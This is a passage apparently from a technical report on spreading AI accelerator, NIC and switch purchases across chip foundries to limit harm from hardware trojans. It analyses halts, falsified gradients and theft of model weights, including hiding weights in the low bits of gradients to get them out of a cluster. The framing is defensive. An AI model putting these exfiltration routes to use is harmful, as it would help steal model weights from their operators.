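| Rubin | NVIDIA | TSMC 3nm | TSMC CoWoS-L; HBM4 |
| MI455X | AMD | TSMC 2nm and 3nm | TSMC CoWoS-L and SoIC, some work reportedly at ASE; HBM4 |
| TPU 8t | Google (Broadcom) | TSMC 3nm family; one report of 2nm | TSMC CoWoS; HBM3E |
| Trainium3 | Amazon (Alchip, Marvell) | TSMC 3nm, reportedly | TSMC CoWoS; HBM3E |
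| Maia 200 | Microsoft | TSMC 3nm | Packager —; HBM3E |
| MTIA, second generation (2024) | Meta (Broadcom) | TSMC 5nm | Packager —; no stacked memory |
| Gaudi 3 (2024) | Intel | TSMC 5nm | Packager —; HBM2E |
| AI5 | Tesla | TSMC, and Samsung 2nm | — |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | SMIC (China), reportedly | Packager —; stacked memory of Huawei's own design |

A dash means the company statements and press reports used for the table do not identify the supplier. Intel's row may be the most surprising, because Intel owns foundries but had TSMC make its accelerator.

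Network chips add little variety.

| Network chip | Kind | Designer | Foundry and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 6 | Switch | Broadcom | TSMC 3nm |
| Rubin-generation NVLink and network switches | Switch | NVIDIA | TSMC |
| Teralynx T100 | Switch | Marvell | TSMC 3nm |
| Silicon One G300 | Switch | Cisco | TSMC 3nm |
| Rubin-generation network chip | NIC | NVIDIA | TSMC |
| Vulcano | NIC | AMD | — |
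| NIC inside Maia 200 | NIC | Microsoft | TSMC 3nm |

AMD's Helios rack for the MI455X includes its Vulcano NIC (AMD, 2026). According to Lockwood's *Maia 200*, Microsoft's NIC is on the same die as the accelerator. An operator who buys Maia 200 therefore can't choose a different foundry for the NIC, and anyone who sabotages the masks has access to both the NIC and the accelerator.

### Three designers, one foundry

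Suppose an operator fills a cluster with equal numbers of NVIDIA's Rubin, AMD's MI455X and Google's TPU 8t, leaving aside whether Google would supply them. A count of the organisations behind the three gives:

- Designers: three, plus Broadcom as Google's partner.
- Foundries: one, TSMC.
- Packagers: TSMC for all three accelerators, with ASE perhaps doing part of the work on AMD's.
- Memory makers: at most three, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM outside China.

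NVIDIA buys memory from all three makers, so a cluster with only NVIDIA accelerators might already contain stacks from each, without any mixing of accelerator suppliers. The proportions also change with supply. DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that SK Hynix was considering cutting the HBM4 it planned to ship to NVIDIA that year by 20–30%, and DIGITIMES's *News tagged Rubin* (2026) reported a series of visits by NVIDIA to the Samsung site that packages HBM4. An operator who wanted to spread the memory risk would have to ask who made the stacks in each accelerator, because the accelerator's brand doesn't identify the memory maker.

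Adding Marvell's switches would bring in another designer but still leave the cluster with one foundry. To get a large training accelerator that is already on sale and made by a second foundry, the operator would have to buy from Huawei. Its chips probably come from the Chinese foundry SMIC, which is independent of TSMC in ownership and location. However, an American laboratory would face legal problems in buying from Huawei, and would be adding a supplier under the influence of a rival state.

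Using different designs from one foundry still gives some protection. The three accelerators have different masks, so someone who could alter only one customer's masks would reach only a third of the cluster. Reaching all of it would take three trojans, each fitted to a different layout, which is more work and involves more people who might notice. But this protects only against an attacker with limited access. If TSMC's management cooperated, or a government compelled it to, the attacker would have time to work on all three designs, and the foundry would be a common cause of compromise across the cluster.

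### Samsung and Intel as second foundries

Outside China, only Samsung and Intel are plausible alternatives to TSMC for the most advanced chips. Samsung has the clearer order, a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla at a new plant in Taylor, Texas, which started production early (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*). Tesla's AI5 chip is the best example of a single design made at two foundries, although it is mainly meant for driving cars, not training large models.

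Samsung's other AI business was less certain. Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, described a reported contract to make chips for Anthropic, and Schilling, in *Samsung-Foundry*, added Meta as a customer for both fabrication and packaging. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) repeated a report that Samsung had orders from, or was negotiating with, Google, NVIDIA, AMD and others. Because that list doesn't separate orders from negotiations, it is hard to tell how many of these companies will receive chips. None of these reports describes a Samsung-made accelerator already in use in a large training cluster.

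Intel is further behind as a foundry for other companies. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unnamed company would use an improved version, 18A-P, which had entered risk production in June, the stage when a foundry makes small batches to prove that a process works. Tan also gave 18A's yield, the share of chips that are usable, as 70%, but *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) notes that he did not say which measure he meant.

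Earlier announcements give some reason for caution. In 2024 Amazon and Intel planned to develop an "AI fabric" chip on 18A, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS enters multi-year, multi-billion dollar custom chip deal with Intel*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor* described an unconfirmed report that Intel would make an accelerator for Microsoft, but TSMC made the Maia 200. The Japanese designer Socionext announced in August 2026 that it would use 18A-P. Tan still spoke of a first customer in November, so those plans had presumably not become firm orders, though Intel has not explained how it counts customers.

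TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) reported that all eight chip designers in its title were evaluating Intel's next process, 14A. Volume production is due to start in 2028, according to Shilov's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026). An operator who insists on accelerators from an American-owned foundry may therefore have to wait until near the end of the decade.

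Intel has had more success with packaging. Its method, EMIB, joins chips with small silicon bridges and competes with CoWoS. CoWoS is sold out through 2027, according to *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026), and Google has reportedly reserved a large amount of Intel's capacity for 2028. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, called the newest version of EMIB the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators. Microsoft will also use EMIB for one of its own chips, but neither company has disclosed which chip or when production will start.

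Using a second packager gives another company the chance to tamper with an accelerator, as when TSMC makes a TPU's computing chips and Intel packages them. The second packager improves security only if the operator also has accelerators that Intel never handled. Even then, it helps only against trojans added in packaging, because TSMC would still have made the computing chips in both groups.

### Why a design cannot simply move

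The obvious way to get a second foundry is to send it the same design, as Tesla did with its AI5 chip. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the TSMC and Samsung versions would differ slightly because "they translate designs to physical form differently" (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

The description of the chip's logic carries over to another foundry, but almost everything after that depends on the foundry. Each foundry supplies its own library of ready-made gates and memory cells, with particular sizes and speeds, and its own rules for how close together wires may run. The designer's software must choose new gates, place them again and route the wires between them. This changes when signals arrive, so engineers have to find and fix the paths that have become too slow. High-speed analogue circuits such as SerDes are harder to move because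 their behaviour depends on the exact properties of the transistors. Their supplier has to redesign them for the new process or provide another version. The foundries' processes can also differ in basic structure. Intel's 18A brings power to the transistors from the back of the wafer, whereas TSMC's 3nm process brings it from the front, where the power lines compete for space with the signal wires.

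The designer then needs new masks, engineering samples and a fresh round of tests before mass production. Industry estimates for developing a chip at 2nm or 3nm run to several hundred million dollars. A second version costs less than the first because the logic already exists, but the designer has to pay again for the physical design, masks and testing. Tesla had planned its AI5 chip for both TSMC and Samsung, yet Samsung's version reached tape-out, the point at which the finished layout goes to manufacturing, several months after TSMC's, according to *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026). A designer who had planned only for TSMC would probably need longer. NVIDIA releases a new generation about once a year, so a long delay could make the second version obsolete soon after it arrived.

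Moving a design between related processes at one foundry is much easier. Intel, for example, describes 18A-P as fully compatible with designs for 18A. But such a move does little to protect against a trojan from that foundry.

Despite the cost, one design made at two foundries may suit this purpose better than two brands made at one. A foundry-level trojan in TSMC's version would not be in Samsung's, because each foundry makes its own masks. Both versions would run the same software, which would avoid much of the difficulty of training one model on unlike chips. They would still share a designer, its software and possibly some circuit blocks. The operator would also depend on the designer to pay for the second version, since a buyer cannot port another company's chip.

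### Two plants, one company

A cheaper step would be to buy the same chip from two plants of one foundry. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as in Taiwan, and AMD plans to have its next server CPU made at both, according to AI Gossip. Samsung has plants in South Korea and Texas. Each foundry uses the same or nearly the same process at both sites, which removes most of the work of porting the design.

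How much it helps to buy chips from two TSMC plants depends on where in the company the attacker is. If a technician replaces a mask in Taiwan, chips from Arizona are safe as long as Arizona uses its own copy. But if someone alters the data used to make every copy, both plants print the same trojan. Chips from both plants may also be packaged at the same site. TSMC's first Arizona wafers for AI accelerators had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, where an attacker could have reached the output of both plants. A government with direct power over only one plant could still pressure the managers responsible for both.

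Using separate plants run by the same company thus gives some protection against an insider at one plant, but little against the company itself. It also makes inspection somewhat easier. Chips printed from the same layout should match, so a buyer could have a laboratory photograph samples from both plants and compare them, without needing the designer's confidential layout. This would catch a change made at one plant if the samples included an affected chip, but it would miss a change in the mask data that both plants use.

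## Which harms spreading suppliers reduces and which it makes more likely

If an operator did find three foundries with nothing in common and bought a third of the cluster's chips from each, the effect on the cluster's security would depend on how many foundries an attacker must compromise to cause a given harm.

### The arithmetic of three foundries

Let *p* be the probability that a given foundry has put a trojan in the operator's chips, and assume for now that a trojan at one foundry doesn't make a trojan at another more likely. Nobody knows the value of *p*, so the 2% in the examples below is only an illustration.

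Suppose each foundry has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. If one foundry makes everything, there is a 2% chance that the whole cluster is compromised. With three foundries, the chance that all of them are compromised falls to 0.02³, or 8 in a million, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The expected share of compromised chips stays at 2%, because each chip still has a 2% chance of coming from a compromised foundry.

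For *k* foundries, the two probabilities are

P(all) = *p*ᵏ

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

P(all) shrinks very quickly as the operator adds foundries, while P(at least one) grows to roughly *kp* when *p* is small. Some harms need at least two of three foundries, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 0.12% when *p* is 2%.

Mixing therefore replaces a small chance of total compromise with a larger chance of partial compromise. Let *h* be the harm from trojans in a third of the chips, as a fraction of the harm from trojans in all of them. With one foundry, the expected harm is 2% of the maximum. With three, there is a 5.76% chance that exactly one is compromised, so the expected harm is about 5.76% × *h*, plus at most 0.12% from cases where two or three are. So mixing reduces the expected harm only if *h* is below about one third. If *h* is higher, mixing makes the average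 outcome worse, even if partial compromise does less harm than total compromise.

The foundries also need to be about equally trustworthy. If the third one had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one bad foundry would be 13.6%. An operator who adds a doubtful supplier for the sake of variety takes on most of that supplier's risk.

### Halts and recovery

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all the accelerators finish a step before any of them starts the next. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in training runs, says that when one participant stops, the others can't complete the current step, and the job has to resume from a state they all agree on. A trojan in any one foundry's accelerators can therefore halt the run. Mixing raises the chance of a halt from 2% to 5.9%.

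Mixing helps after a halt, because two thirds of the accelerators still work. Suppose a 90-day run halts on day 45. The remaining accelerators need 67.5 days to do the other 45 days' work, so the run finishes 22.5 days late. In a cluster from one foundry, no accelerators still work, and the operator has to wait for new ones. If replacing them took 180 days, the expected delay would be 3.6 days with one foundry and 1.4 days with three, including the rare cases in which accelerators from two or three foundries fail. Mixing gives a shorter expected delay if replacing the whole cluster would take more than about 70 days, which seems likely while advanced packaging is sold out. These estimates leave out any speed lost by mixing.

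Restarting on the surviving chips is only quick if the software can drop part of the cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cluster of that many GPUs at Meta has a failure about every 18 minutes. A full restart took 10 of those minutes, leaving 44% of the time for training. The paper's solution is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. Only the replica with the failed GPU restarts, while the others keep training. When the restarted replica returns, it copies the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for that step, after which all the replicas have the same weights again. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

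In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues train groups of accelerators, called learners, separately. The learners send updates to a central program that runs on ordinary processors and doesn't wait for missing learners. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each interrupted about once a year, eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. They also trained a small model with four learners on one type of TPU and four on another, and its test scores were close to those of a fully synchronised run.

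Both teams addressed accidental failures scattered across the cluster, not the sudden loss of a third of it. But Douillard and colleagues' central program can proceed with a single learner, so in principle their system would keep training after losing one brand's hardware.

This works only if each replica or learner contains one brand of accelerator. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, instead gave chips from four makers different stages of a pipeline, and trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips. If every pipeline depends on every brand, a trojan that disables one brand halts all of them, just as one manufacturer could halt all 40 groups of chips in Myst. Losing the missing stage's weights is a smaller problem, because the operator can reload them from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and may not even need one. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is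 Not Lost*, replaced a lost middle stage with a weighted average of the neighbouring stages and continued training, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But the surviving accelerators would still have to take over the missing layers and might not have enough memory for them.

The effect of mixing switch chips depends on where they sit in the network. If a rack has only one switch, its accelerators are cut off when that switch stops, whatever brand the other switches are. Higher in the network, several switches usually offer parallel routes between the same racks. If those switches are of different brands, a trojan in one brand reduces the network's capacity without splitting the cluster.

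### What a compromised accelerator can read

An operator can restart a halted run but can't retrieve stolen weights, and a thief needs only one complete copy. What an accelerator with a trojan can read depends on how the operator divides the run among the accelerator suppliers.

| Division between brands | Weights that one brand handles | If that brand stops | If it falsifies results |
|---|---|---|---|
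| Data parallelism, each brand training whole copies | All | Other brands' copies survive | False gradients enter the sum that every copy receives |
| Data parallelism, each copy's weights spread over all brands | All, during every step | Every copy loses some of its weights | False gradients and false weights reach the other brands |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Every layer is incomplete | False partial results enter every layer |
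| Pipeline parallelism | Its own layers | Every pipeline lacks those layers | False activations reach later layers, and false gradients reach earlier ones |

Even if the weights are spread over all the brands, a trojan in one brand could still copy all of them. In Fan and colleagues' memory-saving scheme, each accelerator collects the rest of the weights from its peers, and a trojan could copy them as they arrive. Tensor parallelism limits each accelerator to a slice of the weights, but it usually stays inside one rack. If all the accelerators in that rack are the same brand, they hold all the slices between them.

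Giving each brand whole copies of the model protects best against a halt and worst against a leak. A trojan from any one foundry is enough to read the entire model, which gives a leak a probability of 5.9%, while stopping every copy requires trojans from all three foundries. If each brand handles its own pipeline stages instead, the two probabilities swap, because a trojan from any one foundry can halt the run but reading the whole model requires trojans from all three.

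Mavroudis and colleagues faced the same conflict in Myst, where requiring more of the shares to use a key improves secrecy but reduces availability. A mixed cluster could copy the intermediate setting, in which any two of three shares are enough. The operator would cut the model into three stages and run two pipelines, with brands A, B and C taking stages 1, 2 and 3 in the first, and C, A and B taking them in the second. If A's chips stopped working, C would still have stage 1, B would have stage 2 and both would have stage 3, so the operator could assemble one complete pipeline from the remaining chips. The drawback is that each brand would have two thirds of the layers instead of one third. A complete leak would still take two compromised foundries, with a probability of 0.12%, and so would losing every copy of a stage.

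It is unclear how useful those layers would be to a thief. Blagoev and colleagues' results suggest that someone with nearly all of a model could fill a small gap in the middle with some further training. Their simple averaging method didn't work for the first and last stages, so it may be best to give those stages to the most trusted supplier. They did not try to rebuild a model from only a third or two thirds of its layers.

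One brand's chips may also process more of the model's layers over time, because operators move work around after failures. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in training by volunteers over the internet, where an attacker could leave and rejoin until they had collected every stage. Its defence regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages so that the changes cancel out. In a toy version with single numbers, one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 4, for a total of 12. Multiplying the first weight by 5 and dividing the second by 5 gives 15 and 0.8. The product is still 12, but a thief who copied the 3 before the change and the 0.8 after it would get 2.4. For real stages, the defence uses large random matrices and their inverses instead of multiplying and dividing by a single number.

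Long and colleagues assembled a model of about 1 billion parameters from mismatched layers in this way. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch, while the defence added 1.6% to training time. They tested the defence on small models and simulated the participants on a single machine. The defence also assumes that the attacker never holds every stage at the same moment, so an operator would still have to restrict each brand to certain stages at any one time.

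### Mixing along a path

All these examples mix suppliers within a role, meaning that several brands do the same job. Suppliers can also be mixed along a path, so that data passes through parts from different foundries as it crosses the cluster. For example, foundry A might make all the accelerators, foundry B all the NICs and foundry C all the switch chips.

To leak the weights, an attacker has to read them and get them out. A NIC can potentially do both. In the system that Tang and colleagues built, each accelerator registers areas of its memory for the NIC to use, and the machines exchange keys that give access to those areas. But the NIC itself normally checks such keys, so a trojan in the NIC could ignore them. If the operator buys accelerators from A and NICs from B and changes nothing else, either foundry could be the source of a leak, and the probability of one rises from 2% to almost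 4%.

Three further measures would force the attacker to compromise both:

- The accelerator encrypts data before the NIC reads it, using a key that the NIC never receives.
- Some other chip confines the NIC to the memory that holds the encrypted data.
- The network blocks traffic to any destination outside the training run.

If the operator encrypts all the training traffic, a compromised NIC can't read it. A compromised accelerator can read the weights but has no way to send them outside the cluster, so a leak requires both parts to be compromised. If foundries A and B each have an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.04%. Buying from both can therefore nearly double the risk of a leak or reduce it fifty-fold, depending on how the operator sets up the cluster. Encrypting all the traffic would probably make each training step somewhat slower.

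The NSA's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products is a government precedent for this approach. It requires two independent layers of encryption, one inside the other, when the data crosses an untrusted network. The layers normally come from different manufacturers, which makes it less likely that one flaw exposes the data. A single manufacturer may supply both if the two products' software is significantly different and the manufacturer documents that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two vendors. It must also list what the products have in common, including cryptographic hardware, software libraries and development teams. Products from different manufacturers count as independent without this comparison, so the diversity rule alone doesn't exclude two products with chips from the same foundry, though each product goes through a separate supply-chain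 assessment.

Layered encryption is only partly comparable to a training cluster, because both layers can protect a message for its entire journey, while an accelerator has to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

Mixing along a path also reduces availability. If A makes every accelerator, B every NIC and C every switch chip, a trojan from any of them can stop the whole cluster. The probability of a complete halt is 5.9%, compared with 2% for a single foundry and 8 in a million when three brands each supply complete machines that run separately. The only advantage for availability is that new NICs or switches might be quicker to obtain than new accelerators.

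### Data hidden in permitted traffic

One objection to the 0.04% figure is that a compromised accelerator may not need to contact an outsider, because it could hide the weights in traffic the network has to allow.

A trojan could hide a lot of data in gradients. In Avesani and colleagues' example, the gradient consists of 128 million two-byte numbers. A trojan that replaced the lowest bit of each could hide 16 megabytes in one training step and the entire 256-megabyte model in 16 steps, probably with little effect on training. An uncompromised NIC would deliver this traffic like any other, and encryption would help the attacker by preventing other devices from inspecting the numbers.

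However, the hidden weights would only reach another accelerator in the same cluster. To leave it, they would have to be hidden in something like a log file, a saved copy of the model or the finished model's answers to users. These routes can carry much less data per second than the links between accelerators. Sending out the 4 terabytes of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 46 days at 1 megabyte per second, and about 127 years at 1 kilobyte per second. The operator could therefore use a chip from a different foundry to limit how much data leaves the cluster, without having to recognise which parts of it are suspicious. This would not protect small secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would get through in a fraction of a second at either speed.

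The objection can also apply when no rack has accelerators and NICs from the same foundry. Suppose one rack has accelerators from foundry A and NICs from B, a second has accelerators from B and NICs from C, and a third has accelerators from C and NICs from A. An accelerator in the first rack could hide weights in the gradients it sends to the third, where a NIC from A could extract and forward them. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the compromised accelerator does the encrypting. To make a leak depend on two foundries, the operator would have to use each foundry for only one type of part throughout the cluster, which is very difficult while TSMC makes most accelerators and most switch chips.

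### Falsified results

Without checking, mixing also makes corruption more likely. Gradients from one compromised brand reach every copy of the model, and summing them doesn't limit how much a single participant can contribute. Salpekar and colleagues traced one accidental error to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Numerical errors of this general kind interrupted a training job on about 32,000 GPUs 37 times. Seven servers caused the errors, and each investigation took several hours to several days. An attacker would presumably choose changes that are harder to notice than these accidental ones.

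To find faulty servers, Meta's engineers turn off the software features that make results vary, run the same training steps several times, and compare the saved states. A server that occasionally makes mistakes stands out. But if every GPU contains the same trojan, they may all give the same wrong answer, and no server stands out. A cross-check against a chip from another foundry can therefore catch an error that any number of identical chips would miss.

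With two foundries, a false result goes unnoticed only if both are compromised and their chips return the same false answer. The probability of this is at most 0.04%. If the two chips disagree, a chip from a third foundry can break the tie, so the run can continue while the operator investigates the chip that was outvoted. However, any two compromised foundries can then outvote the uncompromised one, with a probability of 0.12%. If the operator instead stops the run whenever the three chips disagree, the chance of an unnoticed error falls to 0.0008%. All of this assumes that the operator can tell a false result from the small differences between uncompromised chips of different designs.

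Repeating the whole run on a second supplier's hardware would double the computing, so an operator might repeat only a random 1% of it. A trojan that falsified 100 computations would then escape detection 37% of the time, and one that falsified 1,000 would almost never escape. But if the attacker needed only one false result, the trojan would escape 99% of the time.

Detection also has to come early enough. *SCOUT* explains that a run should restart from the latest checkpoint known to be complete and clean, but that once someone finds a false result, it may be hard to tell which checkpoints came before the first false result.

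### When the foundries share a cause

All these figures depend on independence, and real suppliers overlap. Reliability engineers have a simple way to include this, the beta-factor model, which comes from the study of backup equipment in nuclear power plants. It divides the probability of failure into a part that affects one component at a time and a part that affects all of them at once. The fraction β is the size of the shared part. For three foundries,

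P(all) = β*p* + (1 − β*p*) × ((1 − β)*p*)³

If half of each foundry's 2% chance of being compromised comes from a shared cause (β = 0.5), that cause has a probability of 1%, and each foundry has a separate 1% chance of being compromised. The probability that all three are compromised is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01³, or about 1.0001%.

| Foundries compromised | One foundry | Three, independent | Three, half the risk shared |
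|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.0008% | 1.0% |
| At least two | — | 0.12% | 1.03% |
| At least one | 2% | 5.9% | 3.9% |

If half of each foundry's risk comes from a shared cause, total compromise is about 1,250 times as likely as it is with independent foundries. The chance of at least one compromise falls, because more of the compromises happen together. A shared cause also weakens the other defences that fail only when two foundries are compromised. A leak along a path with separate accelerator and NIC foundries and an unnoticed error in a two-way cross-check would each have a probability of about 1%, up from 0.04%.

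Even a small overlap, with β at 5%, raises the chance that all three foundries are compromised to 0.1%, more than 100 times the figure for independent foundries. That is still a twentieth of the risk with one foundry, so mixing would reduce the risk of harms that require all three to be compromised.

Engineers estimate β for pumps and generators from decades of failure records, but no such records exist for trojans. β would also depend on the attacker. For three brands of accelerator made by TSMC, β may be close to zero if the attacker is a technician with access to one customer's masks. If the attacker is TSMC's management, β is close to 1, and the chance that all three brands are compromised is about 2%, the same as for one brand.

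## Why NVLink and InfiniBand favour a single supplier

Chips from independent foundries would have to exchange data fast enough to train one model. NVIDIA designs the switch chips for two of the main networks that carry this data, NVLink inside the rack and InfiniBand between racks. How far an operator can mix suppliers therefore depends partly on which NVIDIA parts another company can replace.

### How NVLink shares memory

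NVLink lets a GPU use another GPU's memory almost as if it were its own, whereas machines on an ordinary network send each other messages. When a program on one GPU reads an address in another GPU's memory, the hardware sends the request over NVLink and returns the data without involving a NIC. A GPU can also add a number to a value in another GPU's memory in a single step, so two GPUs adding at the same moment don't overwrite each other's results.

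NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016 and two years later added a switch chip, which let eight GPUs reach each other at full speed. The current switches connect all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA gives each GPU's NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second, or 1.8 in each direction. For traffic that leaves the rack, each GPU has 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second of NIC capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A GPU can therefore send data nine times as fast within its rack as out of it.

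Shared memory also creates a risk, because a trojan in one GPU could use NVLink to read any memory the other 71 have shared with it. If a rack held accelerators from several makers, a trojan in one maker's chips could copy weights directly from the memory of the others. Limiting each rack to one maker would prevent this, although accelerators from different makers would still exchange data over the scale-out network.

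### Why tensor parallelism stays inside the rack

Suppose eight accelerators use tensor parallelism to train a model with 100 layers and about 320 billion parameters. The model represents each token as 16,384 two-byte numbers, and the accelerators process 8,192 tokens at a time.

1. The activations for one AllReduce take up 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or 268 megabytes.
2. In a ring of eight, each accelerator sends 2 × 7/8 times that amount, or 470 megabytes.
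3. With four AllReduces per layer and 100 layers, each accelerator sends 188 gigabytes in total.
4. This takes about 0.1 seconds over NVLink, at 1.8 terabytes per second, and 0.94 seconds through the NICs, at 0.2.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 2 quadrillion operations for each of the eight accelerators. If an accelerator sustains 5 quadrillion per second, a tenth of the peak that NVIDIA's figure for the whole rack implies, the arithmetic takes 0.4 seconds. The batch would then need at most 0.5 seconds with NVLink. It would need 1.3 seconds through the NICs if the accelerators waited for every transfer, and 0.94 seconds even if they could keep computing during every transfer. Processing more tokens at once wouldn't help, because the arithmetic and the traffic grow in the same proportion.

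Operators keep each tensor-parallel group inside one NVLink domain, the set of accelerators connected by a single NVLink network. AMD's accelerators have no NVLink connection, so they can't share a domain with NVIDIA's. The accelerators in a rack therefore normally all come from one supplier, and an operator mixes suppliers by adding whole racks.

This hardly restricts the share of accelerators each designer can supply. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 1,400 racks of 72, which an operator could easily divide among three designers. NVIDIA plans domains of up to 1,152 accelerators, but even at that size the cluster would have about 87 domains.

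Racks of different makes can exchange gradients, or activations between pipeline stages, but splitting individual layers between them would be too slow. An operator therefore can't limit each make to a slice of every layer. To keep any one make from handling the whole model, the operator has to give each make certain pipeline stages instead.

### InfiniBand

InfiniBand dates from around 2000, and supercomputers used it long before AI clusters did. It supported RDMA from the start, while Ethernet gained this later. InfiniBand's links are also lossless, because the receiver reports how much free space it has and the sender waits until there is room. An ordinary Ethernet switch drops packets when its memory is full, and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. Lossless links suit synchronous training because one late packet can hold up every accelerator.

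The drawback is that a blockage can spread backwards. A NIC with a trojan could stop accepting data. The buffers in the switches leading to it would then fill up and delay traffic for healthy machines, until the switches reached a time limit and discarded the waiting packets.

In an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager finds every device, gives each one an address, works out the routes and loads them into the switches. Ethernet switches usually work out the routes among themselves. Central control makes it easier to spread traffic evenly, but an attacker who took over the computer running the subnet manager could redirect traffic or cut off any machine.

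InfiniBand switches can also carry out part of an AllReduce, a feature NVIDIA calls SHARP. The switches form a tree. Each one adds up the gradients from the machines below it and passes the sum upwards, and the switch at the top sends the total back down. Each accelerator sends its gradient once and receives the total once. In Avesani and colleagues' example, each accelerator would send 256 megabytes instead of the 448 that a ring of eight requires. In a very large ring, each would send close to 512 megabytes, so summing in the switches roughly halves the traffic.

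NVLink's switches do the same inside the rack. A Vera Rubin rack has nine trays of these switches, and according to Tom's Hardware, each tray can perform 14.4 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

A switch that adds gradients is a better place for a trojan than one that only forwards them. A trojan in an ordinary switch would have to correct the checksum of any packet it altered, but one that adds gradients already writes new packets with valid checksums, so the receivers would have no immediate sign that a total was wrong.

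Summation in the switches also conflicts with encryption. A switch can't add numbers encrypted by ordinary methods, so an operator who encrypts gradients from one accelerator to another must either turn summation off or trust the switches with the keys. Turning it off increases traffic. A precaution that adds less traffic would be to occasionally repeat an AllReduce on the accelerators alone and compare the totals.

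InfiniBand is formally an open standard published by an industry group, and several companies used to sell chips for it. NVIDIA bought the leading one, Mellanox, in 2020 and now makes practically all InfiniBand switch chips and NICs.

An operator who chooses InfiniBand gets both the NICs and the switches from NVIDIA, so TSMC probably makes the chips in both. The accelerators can still come from another supplier. Microsoft, for example, has rented out servers with AMD accelerators on InfiniBand.

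### Two libraries with the same commands

Software also ties accelerators of one make together. Training programs usually leave control of the network to a library of collective operations, which detects how the accelerators are connected, chooses a ring or a tree and moves the data. NVIDIA's library is the NVIDIA Collective Communication Library (NCCL), which NVIDIA says is included in every major deep-learning framework.

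NCCL is open source, and AMD adapted it into RCCL for its own accelerators. The two libraries have largely the same commands, so a program written for NCCL needs few changes to run on a cluster of AMD accelerators. In PyTorch, the most widely used framework, programmers select RCCL by the name "nccl".

An accelerator running NCCL can't take part in the same AllReduce as one running RCCL. All the participants have to agree on the order of the ring, the size of each piece of data, where in memory the next piece will arrive, and the signal that it has arrived. Each library sets these details internally and launches programs written for its own maker's chips.

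Nvidia's NCCL and AMD's library can't work together. Other software can connect chips from different suppliers, and Tang and colleagues trained a model on chips from four makers, but somebody has to write and maintain that software. The two libraries also aren't fully independent, because AMD took code from NCCL and a flaw in that code could be present in both.

### What NVLink Fusion opened

In 2025, NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' chips to NVLink. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* reported that, at launch, the programme allowed a custom CPU with NVIDIA's GPUs or a custom accelerator with NVIDIA's CPU. A company couldn't use NVLink to connect its own CPUs to its own accelerators.

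NVIDIA has since relaxed this and now supports a custom CPU, a custom accelerator or both, with any NIC and any scale-out switch. Amazon plans to use NVLink in racks with its own Trainium4 accelerators, Graviton CPUs and network adapters.

The NVLink switches in such a rack still come from NVIDIA, and so does the bridge chiplet inside each accelerator's package. This small chip translates between NVLink and UCIe, an open standard for connecting chips within a package. Everything the accelerator exchanges with its neighbours over NVLink passes through it, including activations and, in some schemes, weights. An operator who bought Trainium4 to reduce dependence on NVIDIA would still have an NVIDIA-designed chip on that path in every accelerator. If TSMC makes the chiplet, as it makes NVIDIA's switches, a trojan inserted at the foundry could affect both brands on that path, whoever made the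 rest of Trainium4.

The open side of the bridge offers some protection against permanent dependence, because a designer could keep most of an accelerator unchanged and attach a different chiplet for another network in a later product. That would require a new package, though, so an operator could not make the change after delivery.

TechRadar, citing TechPowerUp, reported stricter terms than NVIDIA's own description suggests. Custom chips made under the programme must connect to NVIDIA products, and NVIDIA keeps control of switch licensing, the communication controllers and the circuits that drive the links. The report is second-hand, but it is consistent with which parts NVIDIA still supplies.

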